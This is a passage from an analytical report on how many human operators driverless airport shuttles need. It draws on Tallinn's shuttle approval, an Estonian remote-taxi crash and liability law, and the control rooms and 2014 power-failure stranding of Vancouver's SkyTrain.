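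Such an overlap could show whether the remote operator can replace the safety driver, which Singapore's 5,000 km may not show. Each time the safety driver intervenes, the developer can check whether the operator had noticed the same hazard and how much later they would have reacted. If the operator missed five of 20 hazards, the vehicle would not be ready to run without a safety driver, however well it drove the rest of the time. The trial's organisers do not appear to have published such a comparison.

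Zurich's airport buses followed nearly the same order, and the airport attributes this gradual approach to extensive regulations, safety requirements and technical conditions. Its announcement does not name the authority that approved the last step, removing the safety drivers, or the evidence that authority required.

Little is public about Tallinn's authorisation either. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* does not name the regulator that granted it. It is also unclear whether each shuttle needs its own remote supervisor because the approval requires it or because the present control system does. Better software could remove a technical limit fairly quickly, but a legal condition would last until the regulator had evidence that one person can supervise two shuttles safely.

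### Who answers for a vehicle without a driver

A crash in Tallinn shortly before the shuttles were authorised raised the question of responsibility. On 23 July 2026, a taxi owned by the company Bliq collided with another car at a junction while a remote operator was driving it from Jüri, about 15 km away. Nobody was hurt, according to ČT24's *První nehoda dálkově ovládaného taxi vyvolává v Estonsku otázky o odpovědnosti*.

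The light had turned red as the taxi approached, and it stopped on the pedestrian crossing. Police said the operator then decided to drive on anyway. Drivers in the other lanes noticed and gave way, but their cars hid the taxi from a driver in the bus lane, and the two vehicles collided. Bliq said its technology had worked properly and human error caused the crash.

Liability in this case is fairly simple under Estonian law, because a remote operator carries the same responsibility as a driver at the wheel. An insurance manager told reporters that this applies even if the operator sits in another building and drives with a joystick. But clear liability does not prevent crashes, and the transport authority still demanded that Bliq keep a safety driver in the car at all times. The authority evidently no longer trusted remote driving alone to be reliable enough.

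An automated bus is harder to fit into such a rule, because nobody is driving it in the ordinary sense. *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that lawyers consider Estonia's traffic law flexible enough for remotely driven cars but expect gaps to appear as more of them enter service. One lawyer, Albert Linntam, asked what would happen if an unforeseeable fault caused a crash. He thinks the answer depends on what the driver should have done differently. If an automated bus fails to detect a fallen wire and raises no alert, there may be nothing its remote operator should have done differently.

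Insurance has the same difficulty. Marcus Niin, a lawyer at Sorainen, points out in ERR News' *Estonia becomes third EU country to allow self-driving cars on its roads* that Estonia's motor insurance is based on a person's fault, and asks who is responsible when no driver is in the car. In cars with driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is still responsible.

Remote assistance lies between these cases. The officer in Hong Kong ordered a stopped bus to resume, but the bus steered itself into the tractor, and somebody else had designed the system that accepted the order. Under a rule like Estonia's, a court would have to decide whether pressing "resume" amounts to driving. If it does, an operator who supervises 20 buses could be legally responsible for all of them at once, and a careful operator might refuse to supervise more than two or three.

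In the United States, the FAA holds the airport and the organisation operating the vehicle responsible for the financial and operational risks of a test, and its checklist includes meeting the airport's insurance requirements. This works well on a closed site because the owner can refuse entry to an uninsured company. The airport, the supplier and the remote operators' employer can also agree before the first trip who pays for a software fault, a wrong command or a failed data link.

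Such a contract cannot determine whether an operator has committed an offence, but it can protect an operator who is unsure which command to give. An operator who expects to be blamed for a wrong command needs the right to leave a bus where it is and send someone to check, even while other vehicles are waiting for help.

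## Why automated trains and guideway pods still have control rooms

Driverless trains and guideway pods have almost no traffic to interpret, because their tracks keep out other vehicles and nearly all pedestrians. Some have run without drivers for decades and still have control rooms, so the people in those rooms must be doing work other than helping with difficult driving.

### Heathrow's pods

Of these systems, the one most like an airport shuttle is at London's Heathrow Airport, where small pods link Terminal 5 to its business car park. Each of the 21 battery-powered pods carries four passengers and their luggage at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), according to *Heathrow Personal Rapid Transit PRT, London* by Arup, the engineering firm that designed the infrastructure. The pods have a mostly elevated guideway to themselves, so they never have to pass a parked truck or predict what a baggage driver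 will do.

Heathrow's pod system opened in 2011, eight years before Hong Kong's first driverless baggage tractors began work. Women in Transport (2020) reported after a site visit that passengers call a pod with a button and 85% of them don't have to wait. The pods drive themselves along the 2.4-mile (3.9 km) route, but passengers can contact a control room, though Heathrow does not appear to have published how many people staff it.

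The pods were still running in May 2025, though in poor condition. *So who holds the Heathrow Parking Pods contract?* (Atack, 2025) describes peeling paint, worn seat covers and a smell of damp. Firstco, which won the support contract in 2011, denied that it still maintained the pods, and the airport did not answer questions about who did. Atack asks whether the safety systems have decayed too, although worn seats are weak evidence of that. A driver would probably have noticed the damp on the day's first trip and reported it. Without drivers, the airport depends on inspectors and passengers to report such problems.

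### Trains with no staff on board

Railways have their own scale of automation, from 0 to 4. UITP, the international public transport association, cites a tram driven by sight in street traffic as an example of Grade 0. At Grade of Automation 4, or GoA4, trains run fully automatically with no operating staff on board. The grade describes who is on the train, so a GoA4 line can have any number of people in its control room. More than 1,000 km of metro line worldwide run automatically, including 176 km in Riyadh, according to Hilotin's *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*.

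Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has run without drivers since the mid-1980s, is the most useful comparison. Its operator, TransLink, has described the control room in detail and published McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review of two serious breakdowns. According to the review, London's Docklands Light Railway has an employee on every train, although computers control them. Doing the same in Vancouver would have cost almost C$20 million a year, nearly a fifth of SkyTrain's operating budget at the time.

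### What the controllers do

Computers drive SkyTrain's trains, but control operator Annaliese Hunt calls the trains "remote controlled" in TransLink's *Pulling the curtain back on who keeps SkyTrain operating* (2020). She means that no train moves until an operator gives the computers a command. The operator's role is more like giving a stopped bus permission to move than driving it remotely.

Much of the control room's work is keeping people away from trains that are running properly. Maintenance staff need a permit from the control room before going onto the track at night, and operators first cut the power and block automatic trains from that section. More than 100 people may be on the tracks at once, according to Ron Wainwright, SkyTrain's manager for rail operations support, in TransLink's *Step inside the SkyTrain Control Centre* (2023). He says the room is busier between about 12:30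 and 4:30 am, when there are no passengers, than during the day. An airport has the same problem when a contractor needs to dig up a road that driverless buses use.

Passengers also need someone to talk to. TransLink says every SkyTrain car has speakerphones to the control operators and a silent alarm strip above each window. If a passenger has a seizure and nobody can safely move them, the train has to stay where it is. The operators call an ambulance, send an attendant and run other trains in both directions on the remaining track. They may also arrange replacement buses. Track layout can make such disruptions easier to manage. At Heathrow, Terminal 5's driverless people mover is changing from a straight line to a figure-of-eight loop, which Heathrow expects to make it more resilient.

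Copenhagen's driverless metro staffs its control room 24 hours a day and divides the work between traffic controllers, passenger information operators and supervisors, according to Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room*. The metro's owner uses non-combustible materials in trains and stations to reduce the risk of fire, according to Metroselskabet's *Customer satisfaction*. But if a fire starts, someone has to keep other trains away and tell passengers where to go. The control room has direct links to the metro's roaming stewards, the police and the fire service, according to Intelligent Transport's *Underground operations of the Copenhagen Metro*.

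### An alarm caused by birds

Wainwright was showing a visitor round the SkyTrain control room when an alarm indicated that something had passed the end of a platform and entered the track area. The communications operator called out the location. A second operator, responsible for the trains on that line, saw one approaching and applied its emergency brakes. The communications operator then explained the stop to the passengers and brought up the camera view, which showed birds flying through the sensor beams.

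SkyTrain's operators still sent an attendant to check the track. Wainwright says some other railways would rely on the camera, but SkyTrain accepts a slightly longer delay in case the operator has missed someone. An airport has to make the same choice when a bus stops for something that looks harmless on video.

SkyTrain's sensitive track sensors cause many delays. In 2014 they produced about 450 alarms and 275 emergency stops a month, and half of all delays came from these alarms. Many were false, because the pressure sensors on one line reacted to as little as 10 pounds (4.5 kg), which a train could exert by running over a drinks can. After an adjustment to make the sensors safer, emergency stops more than doubled. McNeil Management Services warned that staff might take the alarms less seriously.

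SkyTrain's cars covered 45 million km a year, usually in trains of four, so the trains covered about 940,000 km a month and averaged roughly one alarm every 2,100 km. At this rate, someone would need to check an alarm from Tallinn's shuttles about once every two weeks. The comparison is rough because the number of alarms also depends on stations, leaves and snow, but it shows that even a track with almost no traffic creates regular work for people.

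### The stranding of 21 July 2014

At 12:12 pm on 21 July 2014, an electrician was working alone on a power panel at SkyTrain's control centre while trains were carrying passengers. An uninsulated screwdriver caused a short circuit that cut power to much of the control room. The radio, phones, cameras, public address system and most monitors stopped working. The trains kept running, because the computers that controlled them drew power through a different circuit breaker.

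One monitor with its own backup supply still showed trains moving, but the staff dealing with the failure assumed the trains had stopped. At 12:25 pm, they reset the panel's main switch, thinking this could not disrupt service further. The reset cut power to the train control computers, and every train stopped where it was. If the staff had known the trains were running, they could have used an existing procedure to bring them all to stations, where passengers could get off.

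About half an hour into the delay, some passengers left their trains without permission and walked along the track. Door alarms no longer reached the control room, so staff could not tell where people were. They therefore cut the power to the whole track. That also stopped the air circulation inside the trains, on a day when it was over 20°C outside.

The computers were working again by 1:13 pm, but normal service did not resume until 5:17 pm. Staff took three hours to get everyone off the trains and walk the whole line to check that it was clear. They also had to drive nearly 60 trains by hand to places where the computers could recognise them, and the system could resume control of only one train at a time. The review recorded no injuries.

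SkyTrain's trains were driving themselves correctly until people in the control centre stopped them by mistake. In Hong Kong in August 2025, a bus had likewise stopped correctly before an officer told it to resume. But SkyTrain also needed people to get passengers out, check the track and restart the trains. Better driving software would not have done any of this, though better restart software would have saved hours. Vancouver's newer Canada Line had an automatic restart function, and the review recommended adding it to the older lines. An airport should ask its supplier how long the whole fleet takes to restart after the control room loses power, and whether someone has to visit every vehicle.

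Four days earlier, a faulty circuit board had stopped trains on part of the network, and passengers also began to leave the trains after about 30 minutes. The review therefore suggested that staff aim to reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes. That is a sensible maximum for an airport shuttle too, because passengers who get out on the apron may walk into the path of vehicles or aircraft.

### Why shuttles will probably keep a control room

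After some 40 years of driverless operation, TransLink is building a larger control room. The present one is at capacity, according to TransLink's *Supporting SkyTrain Growth*, and the growing network needs more control capacity, according to its *Laying Tracks for Tomorrow* (2026). The new building will cost C$327 million and should be ready in 2027, according to Daily Hive's *Eight new Mark V trains are now in service*.

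This suggests that road shuttles will keep a control room too, however well they drive. A bus with perfect driving software can still have a flat tyre or carry a passenger who falls ill. Someone has to respond, decide whether other buses can keep running and tell people what is happening. Fleet growth can also cancel out gains in reliability. If an airport goes from two buses to 24 and each bus has 90% fewer faults, the fleet will have 20% more faults than before.

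The argument is convincing for the operators' work, but less so for a separate control room. An eight-seat bus can't justify the same expense as a train that carries up to 500 people, and an airport already has a control centre that handles alarms and road closures. A small shuttle service might need only a trained person there who can answer at any hour, much as a call centre answers lift alarms.

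### How many people the work takes

One operator in a permanent control room can supervise many vehicles. In 2023 SkyTrain had three operators controlling up to 69 trains, or 23 each, while Tallinn had one supervisor per shuttle. Other SkyTrain staff handled power and communications. *SkyTrain OMC Tour*, a blog post by a visitor, reports that the control room has at least eight people around the clock. If that was also true in 2023, there were at most about nine trains per person in the room.

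Copenhagen's metro has about 30 control room staff, with at least five on duty at peak times, according to Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro*. Filling five posts around the clock takes 21 people before allowing for holidays and sickness, so a team of 30 is plausible. About 90 stewards also help passengers and check tickets across the network.

The staff outside the control room matter just as much in Vancouver. In 2014 SkyTrain had 40 to 45 attendants and supervisors on duty for up to 58 trains, or about three people for every four trains. They also covered 33 stations, and the review still found that there were too few of them for a major breakdown. That level of staffing is affordable for a train full of passengers but not for an eight-seat shuttle. An airport that counts only its remote operators could greatly underestimate the cost of a driverless service.

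SkyTrain's controllers do not watch every train continuously. They have access to more than 2,000 station cameras, far more than they could watch at once, and rely on alarms to direct their attention. Some watching is still useful. Wainwright says operators have noticed people sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track, which does not set off the emergency stop system.

People still disagree about whether a driverless train also needs someone on board. On 2 April 2025, a Sydney Metro train ran with a door open during the morning peak. International Business Times Australia's *Sydney Metro Train Door Malfunction Leaves Passengers Stunned, Sparking Safety Concerns* reports that the control centre had tried to fix the door remotely and then contacted two employees on board. City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review* reports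 that the metro's chief executive, Peter Regan, said someone had overridden the door by hand without fully following the procedure.

Union secretary Toby Warnes argued that limited staffing put passengers at risk, but the government rejected calls for staff on every train, according to Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro Safety Faces Scrutiny After Open Door Incident*. The incident gives both sides some support. Employees on board guarded the open door, which nobody could have done from a control room, but a manual override had allowed the train to move with the door open.

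### Where the comparison with shuttles fails

A railway can stop a train for almost any object on the track, because the track is normally meant to be clear. A shuttle that followed this rule on an airport apron would hardly move, because it passes people, cones and baggage tractors all day. Remote shuttle operators therefore have to deal with traffic situations that SkyTrain's controllers rarely face. This makes SkyTrain's ratio of 23 trains per operator an unsafe target for shuttles.

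Shuttles are easier to supervise than trains in other ways too. A stopped train holds up every train behind it, while other drivers can often overtake a stopped shuttle. Medical emergencies and calls for help are also likely to be more common on a train carrying hundreds of people than on a shuttle carrying eight. Heathrow's pods are a better guide than trains to how much help shuttle passengers need when driving is not the problem, because each pod carries only four people and meets no other traffic. However, Heathrow does not seem to have published a log of calls to the pods' control room.
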